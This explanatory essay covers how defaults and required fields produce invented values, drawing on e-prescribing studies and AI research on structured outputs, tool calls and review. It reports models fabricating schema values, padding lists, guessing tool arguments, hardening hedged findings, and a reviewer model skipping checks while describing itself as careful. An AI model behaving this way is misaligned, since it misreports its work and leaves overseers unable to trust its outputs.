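Besides wrong choices, such as a doctor clicking on the wrong drug, forms can contain values that nobody chose. A default fills a field in advance, so an order can go out with a time or dose that the doctor never thought about. A required field can't stay empty, so a person or model that doesn't know the answer must either make one up or abandon the form. In the finished form, these values look the same as ones that somebody entered for good reasons.

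### Metformin at eight o'clock

Metformin is a diabetes drug that patients should take with food. When a doctor at Hospital B in Sydney ordered a 500 mg tablet for the morning, the software set the time to 08:00. Breakfast was at 07:00, and a local rule required doctors to change the time to match. Westbrook and colleagues recorded a timing error whenever a doctor left such a default unchanged. Timing errors rose from 0.03 to 0.26 per admission after the hospital switched from paper to the software.

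Hospital B's default depended only on the word "morning", but Hospital A's also depended on the meal. Doctors at Hospital A picked a prewritten order for metformin "after food", which set the time to 07:30, when the hospital served breakfast. Timing errors there stayed at 0.03 per admission.

The example shows how a default causes an error, but it is less clear how often this happened. Melissa Baysari, one of the researchers, reports in a commentary, *Finding Fault With the Default Alert* (2013), that unchanged default times caused 17 errors per 100 admissions with one of the two products and 3 per 100 with the other. Even the higher rate is well below Hospital B's 26 timing errors per 100 admissions, so unchanged defaults probably don't explain all of them, unless the team classified errors differently in its two papers.

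### Orders that doctors didn't intend

Baysari's commentary discusses a 33-year-old man with epilepsy who was leaving hospital on a drug he hadn't taken before, phenytoin. His doctor's discharge note said 500 mg once daily, but the software filled in "three times daily" on the prescription by default, and the doctor didn't notice. The doctor also dismissed an alert about the high dose, and the pharmacy dispensed the drug without questioning it. Two days later he was having trouble walking, and his mother contacted the medical team. The harm was temporary, and the hospital changed the default to once daily.

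The alert indicated that the dose might be wrong, but only the prose note showed that the doctor had meant something else.

The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority (2013) analysed 324 incident reports involving default values. The most common errors were wrong times (200 reports) and wrong doses (71). Of the 168 reports that identified where the bad value came from, 128 involved a default that somebody had failed to change. In another 19, the software had overwritten what a user entered, and in 16, it had filled in something the user left blank.

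Only four of the reports described harm to a patient. In one, a default stop time cancelled an antibiotic and the patient's temperature spiked. In another, a default note assigned a drug to the respiratory therapists, so the nurses didn't give it, and neither did anyone else. The low number is only somewhat reassuring, because people can't report errors they don't notice, and a plausible default is easy to miss.

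Defaults are especially risky when the task is to record a fact. A patient entering hospital may already take an unusual dose of a drug, but the form defaults to the usual one. For *The impact of computerised physician order entry and clinical decision support* (2018), Pontefract, Coleman and colleagues held focus groups with 16 pharmacists and 11 doctors at two English hospitals. Participants described accepting standard doses by accident, particularly on admissions wards. One doctor guessed that 30% to 40% of pharmacists' messages concerned non-standard doses.

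Defaults also made it harder to trust correct values. A doctor who received a pharmacist's query about a colleague's order often couldn't tell whether the colleague had intended the dose or had just accepted the default. One doctor described changing such orders, assuming they were mistakes. Pharmacists interviewed for *The impact of implementing a hospital electronic prescribing and administration system* complained that the software applied defaults indiscriminately. Both studies recorded perceptions, so they don't show how common these errors are.

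### Better defaults

The influence of defaults can also be useful. *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* (Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial at 36 clinics and emergency departments in New York. At half of them, the form for a new opioid prescription defaulted to 10 tablets. At the others, it kept its old settings, typically 30 tablets or a blank field. Doctors could change the number freely.

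The new default raised the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer by 7.6 percentage points relative to the control sites, and cut the average prescription by about two tablets. Overall, patients were no more likely to need another opioid prescription, or to visit a doctor or hospital, in the following month. The share rose from 38% to 54% at sites with the new default, but it also rose from 28% to 36% at the control sites, so the effect would have looked about twice as large without a control group.

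A lower default can be too low for some patients. In an exploratory analysis, the new default increased repeat prescriptions and emergency visits among patients on the more tightly controlled opioids, compared with those on other opioids. In *Association Between Default Number of Opioid Doses in Electronic Health Record Systems*, Chua, Thorne and colleagues (2022) chose a default sensibly, lowering the number of doses after tonsil surgery from 30 to 12 based on how much earlier patients reported using.

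A hospital can also remove the default and make doctors enter a number. Lord, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults*, found that prescribing fell when one emergency department did this, but their study had no control group. Two earlier studies that Bachhuber and colleagues cite had mixed results. Removing a default works only if the person filling in the form knows what to enter.

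### Placeholders that look like answers

Developers can write defaults into a model's instructions. *SO-Bench* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a test by Apple's researchers of how well models extract data from images, uses a prompt that does this. When the image doesn't contain the answer for a required field, the model should use the schema's default if there is one. Otherwise it should enter the first option for a closed list, 0 for a number, false for a yes-or-no field, 1 January 1970 for a date and "#" for text.

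The prompt forbids hallucinated values, but some of these placeholders can be mistaken for real ones. "#" is clearly not a customer's name, but "false" and the first option on a list are both valid answers. If a model applied these rules to a blank message using the support-ticket schema, it would report a low-urgency billing problem with no refund requested. Only the order number, given as "#" or null, would suggest that the message was empty.

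Feng and colleagues used the same rules to produce the benchmark's reference answers, so models get credit for following them. This is reasonable for a benchmark, which needs one agreed answer for each field. In a system that people rely on, the rules would make missing information look like data.

### The same question in three formats

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested what models do with a required field when there is no answer to find and no instructions about placeholders. A typical input was a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. Usman asked thirteen models how people were reacting. Each model answered in three formats:

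- a few sentences of prose
- a JSON schema with escape values, which were "insufficient evidence" for closed lists and null for text and arrays
- a JSON schema with required fields and no escape values, including a sentiment chosen from a list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quote

The input and the question were the same each time. A program scored the JSON, because any definite value was invented. A second language model judged the prose. The table shows how often each model invented an answer, with 40 trials per cell (53 for Opus with the two schemas):

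| Model | Prose | Schema with escape values | Schema without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Seven other open-weight models | 82–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

Usman proposes two metrics. The Coerced Fabrication Rate is the share of outputs that contain invented values when the schema has no escape values, as in the last column. The Escape Utilization Rate is 100% minus the share of outputs that contain invented values when the schema has escape values. This second rate is 100% for GPT-5.5, 91% for Opus, 42% for Haiku and 10% for Sonnet. Its name is slightly misleading, because a model that ignored the schema and refused in prose would also raise the rate.

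### How much of this is the format's fault?

Usman concludes that the form itself causes hallucination. The evidence is strong for GPT-5.5. Its prose answers stated that it had no reply data. It used the escape values whenever they were available, and invented a reaction in all 40 trials without them. In a second test, on support tickets with untranscribed phone calls, the rate of invented answers was 0% in prose, 0% with escape values and 100% without them.

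Only one model showed the complete reversal, and the other twelve support the conclusion much less well. Eight of the nine open-weight models already invented a reaction in prose 82% to 100% of the time, so the format could not raise the rate much. Sonnet invented reactions slightly less often with a schema than in prose, and so did Gemma 4 26B when the schema included escape values.

The Coerced Fabrication Rate mostly measures whether a model will break the schema, because if a schema allows no honest answer for sentiment, every output that follows it contains an invented value. That is useful to know, but a score of 100% is as much evidence of a badly designed schema as of a dishonest model.

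Some of the invented values are closer to weak guesses. A model has a little evidence when it sees 12,400 likes and answers "positive", or when it answers "frustrated" for a high-priority customer who has contacted the company three times before. It has none when it quotes a reply it was never given.

The inputs are synthetic, which makes the scoring unambiguous but doesn't show how often real documents lack the answer. Since Usman's tests, OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models that might behave differently.

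### Why lists did worse than text

On the support tickets without escape values, GPT-5.5 invented a customer sentiment in all 20 trials but never invented a customer quote. In the quote field, which accepted free text, it wrote that no quote was available. It couldn't do the same for sentiment, because a closed list accepts only its listed values.

Usman puts arrays with a minimum number of items in the same dangerous group as closed lists. The ticket results don't really support this, since GPT-5.5 invented complaints in only 3 of 20 trials. An array of text can hold a disclaimer too.

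A reviewer could therefore get a form where the quote field contains a warning that there is no transcript, while the sentiment field describes the customer as frustrated. A program that reads only the sentiment field would miss the warning.

### Enforcement and refusals

In the main test, Usman asked for the format but did not enforce it, so a model could still refuse. A further test used constrained decoding on five of the open-weight models. All five invented answers in 98% to 100% of trials when the enforced schema had no escape values, and in 100% when it had them.

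Across about 200 trials with escape values, the models used one 12 times for the level of controversy and never for the sentiment, the themes or the quote. Usman argues that the models recognized the option but did not use it wherever that would have meant giving no answer.

That is a strong conclusion to draw from 12 outputs. These five models had already invented reactions in prose at least 82% of the time, so they may have treated the likes as enough evidence of sentiment but not of controversy. Usman did not test GPT-5.5 or the Claude models under enforcement.

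Haiku scored 0% without escape values because it refused the required form all 40 times, explaining in prose why it couldn't honestly fill it in. Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials. In the other two formats, Haiku invented answers in more than half its trials. When the form had escape values, Haiku filled it in and often invented the contents. Perhaps the form without escape values made the lack of evidence more obvious, but the experiment doesn't test that.

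Sonnet described the imaginary crowd 90% of the time but refused all 20 times to describe the customer whose call had no transcript. Usman suggests that training may have taught Sonnet to avoid inventing statements for an individual but to treat a summary of public opinion as harmless. The ticket form also had a field for a word-for-word quote, which made the invention harder to overlook. When the transcript was provided, GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models filled in every field correctly, so they weren't refusing indiscriminately.

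Usman attributes the differences within the Claude family to training rather than size, because the smallest model refused and the middle one complied. Three models are too few to establish the cause, but they show that a developer can't assume a larger model will be more careful.

A refusal in prose is honest, but it breaks a program that requires JSON. On the tickets, Opus did better by ignoring the requested fields and returning valid JSON of its own design, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. Usman calls this a structured refusal. A program can detect it and send the case to a person, but constrained decoding would block it unless the developer had included that format in the schema.

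Instructions in the prompt were a weak substitute for a better schema. Usman told six models not to infer sentiment. With required fields and no escape values, the instruction had no effect on four of them, including GPT-5.5. It stopped phi-4 from inventing values, and Opus invented none with or without it. Each model had only ten trials, and the instruction contradicted the schema, so the models could not obey both.

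### Lists that are too long for the document

*Padding to k* (Barali and Paudel, 2026), the closest follow-up to Usman's work, uses real documents. Barali and Paudel gave eight open-weight models 558 emails, receipts, job advertisements and other texts, each with a known number of relevant items, and asked them to list those items using schemas that set a minimum list length. They fixed their analysis plan in advance.

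One email contained a single request, about how an employee's working time should count towards legal costs. The schema required at least three requests. Qwen3.5-9B returned the real request, a sentence explaining that the answer would be a guess, and "Thanks, Alan".

The table pools results from the eight models. The middle column covers documents that had fewer items than the minimum of three or five, and the right-hand column covers documents that had none when the minimum was one.

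| Schema | Lists with too many items | Lists with an item when there were none |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 34.5% | 34.9% |
| Minimum shown in the prompt | 55.4% | 42.3% |
| Minimum shown, with a note that fewer is fine | 31.0% | 31.8% |
| Minimum enforced | 90.1% | 82.4% |
| Minimum enforced, "N/A" allowed | 51.0% | 30.0% |

These results confirm on real text that requiring a minimum number of entries produces false ones, and that enforcing the minimum makes this much worse. Most of the extra entries were real text from the document, such as Alan's sign-off. When the minimum was shown but not enforced, fewer than a third were entirely invented.

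Barali and Paudel's results also suggest that Usman was too pessimistic about escape values in open-weight models. Allowing "N/A" removed a large share of the false entries, and on documents with no items it more than cancelled the effect of the enforced minimum. The prompt told the models when to use "N/A", which probably helped, as a similar instruction did in Kim and Jung's test with missing options. The two smallest models still rarely used "N/A".

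Checking the format and retrying can replace an honest answer with a padded one, because a truthful list that is too short fails the check. When Barali and Paudel returned such lists with the error message, the share of Qwen3.5-9B's lists with more items than the document contained rose from 10% to 69%. Letting the model think first didn't help. In most of the padded answers, its reasoning mentioned that the document had too few items.

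In practice, schemas rarely require a minimum of three or five items. Of the 9,542 public schemas the pair examined, only 0.3% required two or more items in a list of text or objects, while 7.7% required at least one. The results for documents with no items are therefore the most relevant to ordinary use. The pair tested no closed models.

### Guessing the missing detail in a tool call

A tool call is also a form with fields to fill in. If a user asks an AI agent to buy shares without naming the company, the agent must either ask which one or choose a value for the company field itself. If it chooses wrongly, it can place a real order for the wrong shares.

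*Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) found 223 pairs of requests in a well-known test of tool use. In each pair, one request was complete and the other lacked a value or tool that the agent needed. When something was missing, GPT-5.4 held back from acting 78% of the time, and six other models did so between 52% and 67% of the time. GPT-5.4 acted on the complete requests 83% of the time, so it wasn't simply refusing to act.

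The test gives no credit for holding back when information is missing, because its scoring program skips that turn. After Liu and Han added one line telling GPT-5.4 not to ask questions, it acted without the missing value on 22.8% of the requests that lacked one, up from 11.4%. Its official score in that category rose from 31.5% to 45.0%.

Developers who choose or train models for high scores on such a test would be rewarding guesses, which may help explain why models fill in blanks. Usman similarly attributes the behaviour to companies training models to treat a schema as a strict requirement and admitting ignorance as only a preference. Neither study examined how training changes the behaviour.

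### Giving the model a way out

The easiest fix is to put an escape value in every required closed list. A simple program can search a schema for lists that lack one, and Usman notes that such a check would have flagged every schema behind the 100% scores. It is harder to predict whether a model will use the escape value. GPT-5.5 always did and Sonnet almost never did, so a developer has to test the model on inputs with no answer.

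The same test should include inputs that have an answer, to check that the model doesn't overuse the escape. In Barali and Paudel's study, the note that fewer items were fine stopped most of the padding, but the share of real items that the models left out rose from 17% to 24%. For lists whose length depends on the document, setting no minimum is simpler.

A developer can also make a field optional, so the model may leave it out. But a missing field could then mean either that the document had no answer or that the model didn't check for one. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), a test of data extraction from PDFs, treats a missing field and an explicit null as different results. It counts an omission when the document contains a value and the model leaves the field out, and a hallucination when the correct entry is null and the model supplies a value. A required field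 that accepts null is probably better for oversight than an optional one, since the model has to record explicitly that there is no value.

A structured refusal suits cases where almost none of the form's fields can be filled in, such as the ticket with no transcript. The developer would have to allow two kinds of output, the completed form or a short object with a reason. A refusal is a poor choice when only one field out of twenty is unknown, because it would discard the other nineteen. There is little evidence on how models would use this format, since Opus came up with it by itself and Usman didn't offer it to the others.

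### Recording where a value came from

None of these fixes helps a reviewer tell whether "low urgency" is the model's assessment or a value the software filled in. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority advised hospitals to consider whether users can easily distinguish data entered by a person from data entered by the system. Being able to do so would have helped the doctors in Pontefract and colleagues' focus groups.

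In an AI system, the model can return null, and ordinary code can then add any default and label it as a default. The label is reliable because the code that adds the default also writes the label. In a hospital, a similar record can show that a doctor never changed the suggested dose, but not whether the doctor considered the dose and agreed with it.

Values that the model supplies are harder to label. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants, has useful rules for this. A value in a tool call is acceptable if the user stated it, an earlier tool returned it, or it follows by simple arithmetic from known numbers. Standard conversions, such as changing a date's format, are also acceptable, as is choosing a category that the user's stated intent clearly supports. A value with no such source counts as fabricated.

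A schema could require the model to give one of these sources for each important value. GPT-5.5 might then have marked "frustrated" as a guess from the ticket's priority, and a reviewer could have weighed or ignored that guess. But the source is another required field, and a model that invents a quote can also invent its source. The source field is most useful when it points to something a program can look up, such as a sentence in the customer's message or the result of an earlier tool call.

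## What reviewers see and what the format leaves out

A reviewer rarely sees everything that went into an AI system's answer. The model may be uncertain about the evidence it reads. The schema has fields for some of that uncertainty, and a screen or another program then presents the result. If an uncertainty or a gap in the evidence is lost at either step, the reviewer has to judge the answer without knowing about it.

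### From "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia"

Suppose a radiologist writes "possible pneumonia", and a model has to enter the finding in a form with a single diagnosis field. The obvious entry is "pneumonia". A doctor who reads only the form may then start treatment when the radiologist's wording called for another test.

Models often drop such words in prose too, where no form is to blame. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, had three models summarise 1,200 clinical documents for other clinicians and rewrite them for patients. When a finding survived into the new text, the models kept its original level of certainty only 34% to 46% of the time. In 38% to 45% of cases they turned it into a flat assertion. Telling the models to preserve hedges helped, but the best score was still 63%. (About a third of the original statements were plain denials, such as "no evidence of pneumonia",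 so these figures aren't purely about doubt.)

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the five models tested were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty of a text as to lower it. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, it raised the certainty of 20% of them after one pass and 40% after five. Many AI systems pass text from one model to the next, so a hedged claim may be rewritten several times before a person reads it.

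A well-designed form might preserve doubt better than prose does. Du and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.5 Flash short extracts and asked it to classify the writer's certainty on a five-level scale, which is in effect a closed-list field. The model was right 78% of the time. This task was easier than rewriting a whole document, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the result is a reason to try a certainty field next to the diagnosis field.

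A model's stated confidence can also be informative. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a Qwen model's answers were right 80% of the time when it wrote that it was confident, 42% when it wrote "I believe" or "likely", and 28% when it wrote that it was not sure. A schema with only an answer field leaves this information out. Free text often leaves it out too, since the model wrote no hedge in 67% of its answers. A required confidence field would at least give reviewers an entry for every answer.

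*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a single confidence score can mark an answer as risky without showing what the doubt is about. The model might have been unsure which company the question meant, or it might have found only part of the evidence, and a reviewer would check different things in each case.

The score can also be wrong. *LDP* (2026) tested a system in which one model combined the work of several others. Accurate confidence information made little difference to decision quality. When the experimenters inflated one contributor's confidence to 0.99 and labelled it as verified, average quality fell from 7.65 to 6.85, lower than with no confidence information.

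Emphasis can be lost before the model reads a document. *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads* (2026) compared three ways of converting documents into text for AI agents. All three kept between 61% and 67% of the authors' requirements, but only one recorded which requirements the author had marked as important, for example by colouring them red. None of the three raised an error. Labelling a passage as a critical warning also worked better than passing on the colour code, so in this case added structure conveyed information that plain text had lost.

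### Comments that contradict the order

Many hospital ordering systems have a comment box beside the structured fields, and the two can contradict each other. A prescriber might enter one tablet three times a day in the fields but tell the patient in the comment to take two tablets.

Singh, Mani and colleagues (2009), in *Prescription errors and outcomes related to inconsistent information*, asked pharmacists at one facility to report such contradictions for four months. The pharmacists reported 532 among 55,992 new prescriptions, or just under 1%. The contradictions were most often about the dose, and about 20% of the errors could have caused moderate to severe harm. Palchuk, Fang and colleagues (2010), in *An unintended consequence of electronic prescriptions*, found contradictions in 16.1% of 2,914 prescriptions. This figure is much higher at least partly because they looked only at prescriptions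 that contained free text.

When the comment on a prescription contradicts the rest of it, a pharmacist who reads both can see that something is wrong and phone the doctor. If hospitals removed the comment box, they would eliminate these contradictions without correcting any of the wrong doses.

The comment box can also cause errors. Software that reads only the structured fields will act on them whatever the comment says, and a doctor can type a careless comment under a correct order. *A Preliminary Scoping Review of the Impact of e-Prescribing on Pharmacists* identifies inaccurate entries in the instructions field as the most common root cause of electronic prescribing errors that needed a pharmacist to step in. Ambiguous abbreviations, an old problem with paper, also appear there.

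People also use text boxes for messages that belong elsewhere. *Analysis of medication therapy discontinuation orders in new electronic prescriptions* reports 9,735 new prescriptions in one week, 0.7% of the total, in which the prescriber used a text field to cancel or change a treatment. A separate electronic message exists for cancellations. Pharmacy staff can overlook an instruction in a text field and keep supplying the old drug.

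In other cases the menu is too narrow. *Additional Value From Free-Text Diagnoses in Electronic Health Records* found that doctors' free-text descriptions of patients' complaints contained much information that the drop-down menu had missed.

An AI schema could include a notes field for the same reasons, though the notes help only if somebody reads them. In the example of the support ticket with two problems and one category field, the model could have recorded the lockout in the notes.

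### Pharmacists lose the margin

*Pharmacist-Physician Communications in a Highly Computerised Hospital* describes how pharmacists wrote on paper drug charts to help nurses and to influence what doctors prescribed. The pharmacists in Pontefract and colleagues' focus groups remembered adding a missing time of day, or "MR" for a modified-release tablet. The ordering software didn't let them make these small corrections, so they had to ask a doctor, and they thought they were intervening more often as a result.

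Doctors at the same two English hospitals found the software much better than paper at showing what had changed, but it seldom showed why. A doctor covering a ward at night would often leave a pharmacist's query about a regular medicine for the patient's usual team, because the unusual dose might have a good reason. Some doctors began typing their reasons into another messaging function in the ordering software. Pharmacists in one intensive care unit, where the same system held orders and medical notes, didn't raise the problem, which suggests that keeping the reason beside the order helps.

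The software also helped communication. At one hospital, a pharmacist could attach a message to an order, which avoided interrupting the doctor and let other pharmacists follow it up. At the other, pharmacists had to speak to the doctor, which took longer but let them discuss the order.

Pharmacists in four Newfoundland pharmacies reported making fewer clarification calls once prescriptions were electronic, according to *Impact of Early Electronic Prescribing on Pharmacists' Clarification Calls*. This is good news if the calls were only about handwriting, but a pharmacist who called about an illegible dose may also have asked about the choice of drug. A count of calls can't show how many errors pharmacists caught this way.

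### Twenty records out of 4,772

Information can also disappear between a tool and the AI agent that uses it. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes a research assistant for a historical archive. The archive held 4,772 documents dated 1920, but the search tool returned at most 20. The agent could not see this limit, and the text it received began "Found 20 document(s)".

The fault was in the formatter, the code that turns a tool's result into text for the model; the search itself had worked as intended. The same system had three other types of fault. One tool reported searching a document's full text when it had read only the first million characters. An early draft of that tool presented estimated page numbers as exact. The system also numbered documents and page scans in two separate series, using plain numbers for both, so an agent that used a document's number to fetch a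 scan would get an unrelated scan and no error message.

Jeffries built 40 test cases, ten for each fault, and wrote up each result in two versions, a faulty one that omitted the key fact and a repaired one that included it. The repaired version for the 1920 search, for example, gave the total of 4,772 and warned that the list was incomplete. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro then answered questions using each version.

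In a separate test, Jeffries wrote a false answer for each case, such as that the archive contained exactly 20 documents from 1920. Three AI verifiers judged whether the tool's text supported each false answer.

| What the faulty text left out | Agents' answers with a false or unsupported claim: faulty text | Same, repaired text | Verifiers accepting the false answer: faulty text | Same, repaired text |
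|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the text searched | 100% | 8% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Total number of matches | 62% | 0% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| That a page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Which series a number belonged to | 100% | 94% | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

For the first three faults, all 90 verdicts changed from acceptance to rejection, although the answers hadn't changed. The verifiers had compared each answer with a misleading record and found that the two matched. Adding more verifiers wouldn't fix this, since they would all read the same record.

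A further test examined what the verifiers needed in order to catch these errors. It used 46 false answers that agents had really written from the faulty text, and varied both the question and the evidence. The table shows how often verifiers accepted the answers:

| Question | Tool's text only | With the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

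The models could reject every one of these answers, but only when given the missing facts and asked the right question. A verifier asked whether a tool's output supports an answer can reasonably ignore facts from elsewhere. Many developers ask their verifiers this question because it is easy to answer, and then treat the verdict as a judgement of whether the answer is true.

The 90 out of 90 figure does not estimate how often verifiers fail in ordinary use, because Jeffries chose cases with known faults and the agents had to answer from one result, whereas a real agent could have searched again. The repaired text also included some instructions on how to treat the result, so its effect may not come entirely from the added facts. An audit of two popular open-source agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, found similarly misleading formatters in both. Hermes's file search, for instance, cut long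 lines at 500 characters without marking the cut.

Structured output makes part of the repair easy. The search result could include fields like these:

```json
{
  "results_returned": 20,
  "total_matches": 4772,
  "complete": false
}
```

Ordinary code should fill in the match counts from the database, because the model can't count the matches itself. A stricter format could also reduce mix-ups between document and scan numbers, which clearer wording barely reduced. If documents and scans had different types of identifier, the software could reject a document number in a scan field.

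Fields can also preserve evidence that a conversation loses. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) studied AI agents taking over tasks from other agents. A structured summary of the earlier work kept 93.0% of the relevant file locations that the first agent had come across, while a transcript of that agent's most recent steps kept 12.6%. The summary would have less of an advantage over a full transcript, but a full transcript may be too long for anyone to review.

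### People checking an agent's work

People miss a lot even when the evidence is on the screen. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an AI agent that uses a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, the agent showed a long log of its steps. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 finished attempts were wrong. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed.

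The second study tried three shorter displays of a finished task. When the answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 9 times out of 23 (39%) with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 12 times (52%) with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 15 times (65%) with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. This ranking is tentative because the numbers are small and each display came with different tasks. The participants' explanations are more informative than the ranking. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. One participant liked the checklist because it was the only display that showed what the agent had failed to find.

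In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared the full log alone with the full log plus the checklist. The checklist showed a green tick for each requirement the agent had met, a yellow question mark for each unknown, and a red cross for each contradiction. Adding it raised accuracy from 73% to 77%, or two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the gain came entirely from fewer false alarms.

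People found the errors about 40 seconds faster with the checklist. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 with the log alone. Both differences are uncertain because there were so few participants.

The ticks plausibly caused the extra confidence, because they repeated the agent's own account. If the log contained a false claim that the agent had met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick. One participant said the tick made the system seem "100% confident". This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output and check it too little.

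A tidy table of schema-valid fields might make reviewers less careful in the same way, but these studies don't test that. A direct test would show reviewers the same wrong answer once in prose and once in filled-in fields, and count how often they caught it. The nearest hospital evidence suggests the opposite. At an Australian children's hospital, staff appeared to notice a larger share of clinical errors after orders moved from paper to screen.

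### How much a reviewer checks

AI reviewers can also check too little if they expect the work to be good. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short briefs, each containing nine figures from three companies' accounts. Some briefs had one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong quarter. The reviewer could look up one line of one company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered everything.

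With no lookups, the reviewer caught none of the errors. With one it caught 32%, with three 48%, and with nine 100%. The zero is partly a matter of definition, because an error counted as caught only if the reviewer replaced it with the right figure. Lijo fitted a curve from the theory of searching for lost objects, in which n is the number of lookups:

```
chance of catching the error = 1 − e^(−n / 3.1)
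```

On this curve, each lookup adds less than the one before. It predicts 28%, 62% and 95% for one, three and nine lookups, which only roughly matches the results. The first lookup was especially useful because the reviewer was good at picking a suspicious line. Each later lookup, up to the ninth, added about eight or nine percentage points, with no sign of diminishing returns. The shape of the curve is uncertain because there were only 25 faulty briefs at each level. But a reviewer who spot-checked three lines out of nine missed about half the errors.

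Lijo then let the reviewer decide how much to check. The prompt counted a lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as 600, so checking all nine lines (27 minutes) was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs had an error. In nearly every review, the reviewer checked either all nine lines or none, switching between the two at about that error rate.

This made the reviewer easy to mislead. In one test, 30% of the briefs had an error. When the prompt gave the true rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. But when it gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer made seven fewer lookups on average, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. By the prompt's time estimates, the skipped lookups saved the reviewer 21 minutes per brief but took up 135 minutes of someone else's time.

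The reviewer was still as good at recognising errors as before. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed one, it corrected the figure. A warning to treat claims about the track record as unverified hardly helped, and 17.5% of briefs still went out with errors. Lijo cites a study of AI code review in which removing misleading background information restored detection, while warning about it did not.

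A field marked "verified" or "high confidence" could have the same effect as the false 3%, as the experiment in *LDP* also suggests. A developer could hide such fields until the reviewer has checked the answer. However, the evidence covers only one model, which followed the costs in its prompt, and Lijo did not test people or vary the format of the briefs.

Structure is more clearly useful in a reviewer's instructions. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI reviewers on scientific papers with a 27-word prompt and with a 471-word prompt that listed four kinds of error to look for. The longer prompt caught 8–16 percentage points more of the errors in astrophysics papers and 12–38 more in machine-learning papers. It also raised the share of clean astrophysics papers in which the models reported errors from 1–9% to 17–27%. A more detailed prompt of 5,946 words reduced these false alarms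 to 3–6%. A short checklist may therefore find more errors but waste the time of whoever follows up the reports.

### When a rationale field helps

A rationale field, where the model states the reasons for its answer, can record doubts that the other fields have no room for. In Barali and Paudel's thinking test, for example, a reviewer who read the model's reasoning would have known to distrust most of the padded lists.

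Reasons can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people use AI answers. People tended to rely less on wrong answers when the AI cited sources. Explanations alone could make people rely more on both right and wrong answers, perhaps because an explanation makes an answer feel complete without making it easier to check. General warnings that AI can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects, while descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising.

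These findings suggest that a rationale, like a source field, is most useful when it points to something a reviewer can look up. For example, a reviewer can check "The customer needs invoices by tomorrow" but has almost nothing to check in "The overall tone suggests urgency."

Even a true and relevant reason may not be what determined the answer. Putting the rationale before the answer lets the reasons influence it but doesn't ensure that they do. A model might choose a tool because it came first in the list, as Munot's decision models often did with identical copies, and then describe the tool's merits. The description could be accurate but would apply equally well to the copies the model passed over.

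In 26 of the 40 reviews with the extra warning, Lijo's reviewer described the 3% error rate as unverified and then looked up nothing. Anyone reading those comments would have thought the reviewer was being careful, but the log of its lookups showed that it hadn't checked the figure. A record of what a model did is therefore better evidence of checking than the model's own description.

Rationales are still worth reading because they can reveal problems, such as when the model writes that it guessed the youth price. They are less reliable as reassurance, because the model may have guessed without saying so.

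A developer can test whether a model's stated reason affected its decision by changing the fact it refers to. Suppose a model marks a ticket as low urgency and explains that the customer gave no deadline. The developer can add a deadline to the message and run the model again. If it still chooses "low", the missing deadline probably wasn't the reason.

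## What automatic checks can and cannot verify

Human and AI reviewers often check only part of an AI system's work. A program can check every output the same way each time, at almost no cost.

The best argument for constrained formats is that they make automatic checks easier. A program can check that an invoice's net amount and tax add up to its total if each number is in a labelled field. If a model describes the same invoice in a paragraph, the program first has to find the numbers and may find the wrong ones. A failed check also produces a precise error message, which a developer can return to the model for another try.

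### One invoice, six checks

Suppose a model reads a company's incoming invoices and prepares the payments. A paper supplier sends an invoice for £1,000 plus £200 tax, £1,200 in total. At the bottom of the invoice, the supplier thanks the company for paying last month's, which was £900 plus £180 tax. The model has to fill in the invoice number, net amount, tax and total.

| Check | An error it catches | An error it misses |
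|---|---|---|
| Syntax: is this readable JSON? | A missing brace | A total of "twelve hundred" |
| Type: is the total a number? | "twelve hundred" | 120000 |
| Range: is it between 0 and 10,000? | 120000 | 2100, with two digits swapped |
| Agreement: do net and tax add up to the total? | 2100 | Net 1100, tax 220, total 1320 |
| Source: do these amounts appear on the invoice? | 1320 | Last month's invoice number and amounts |
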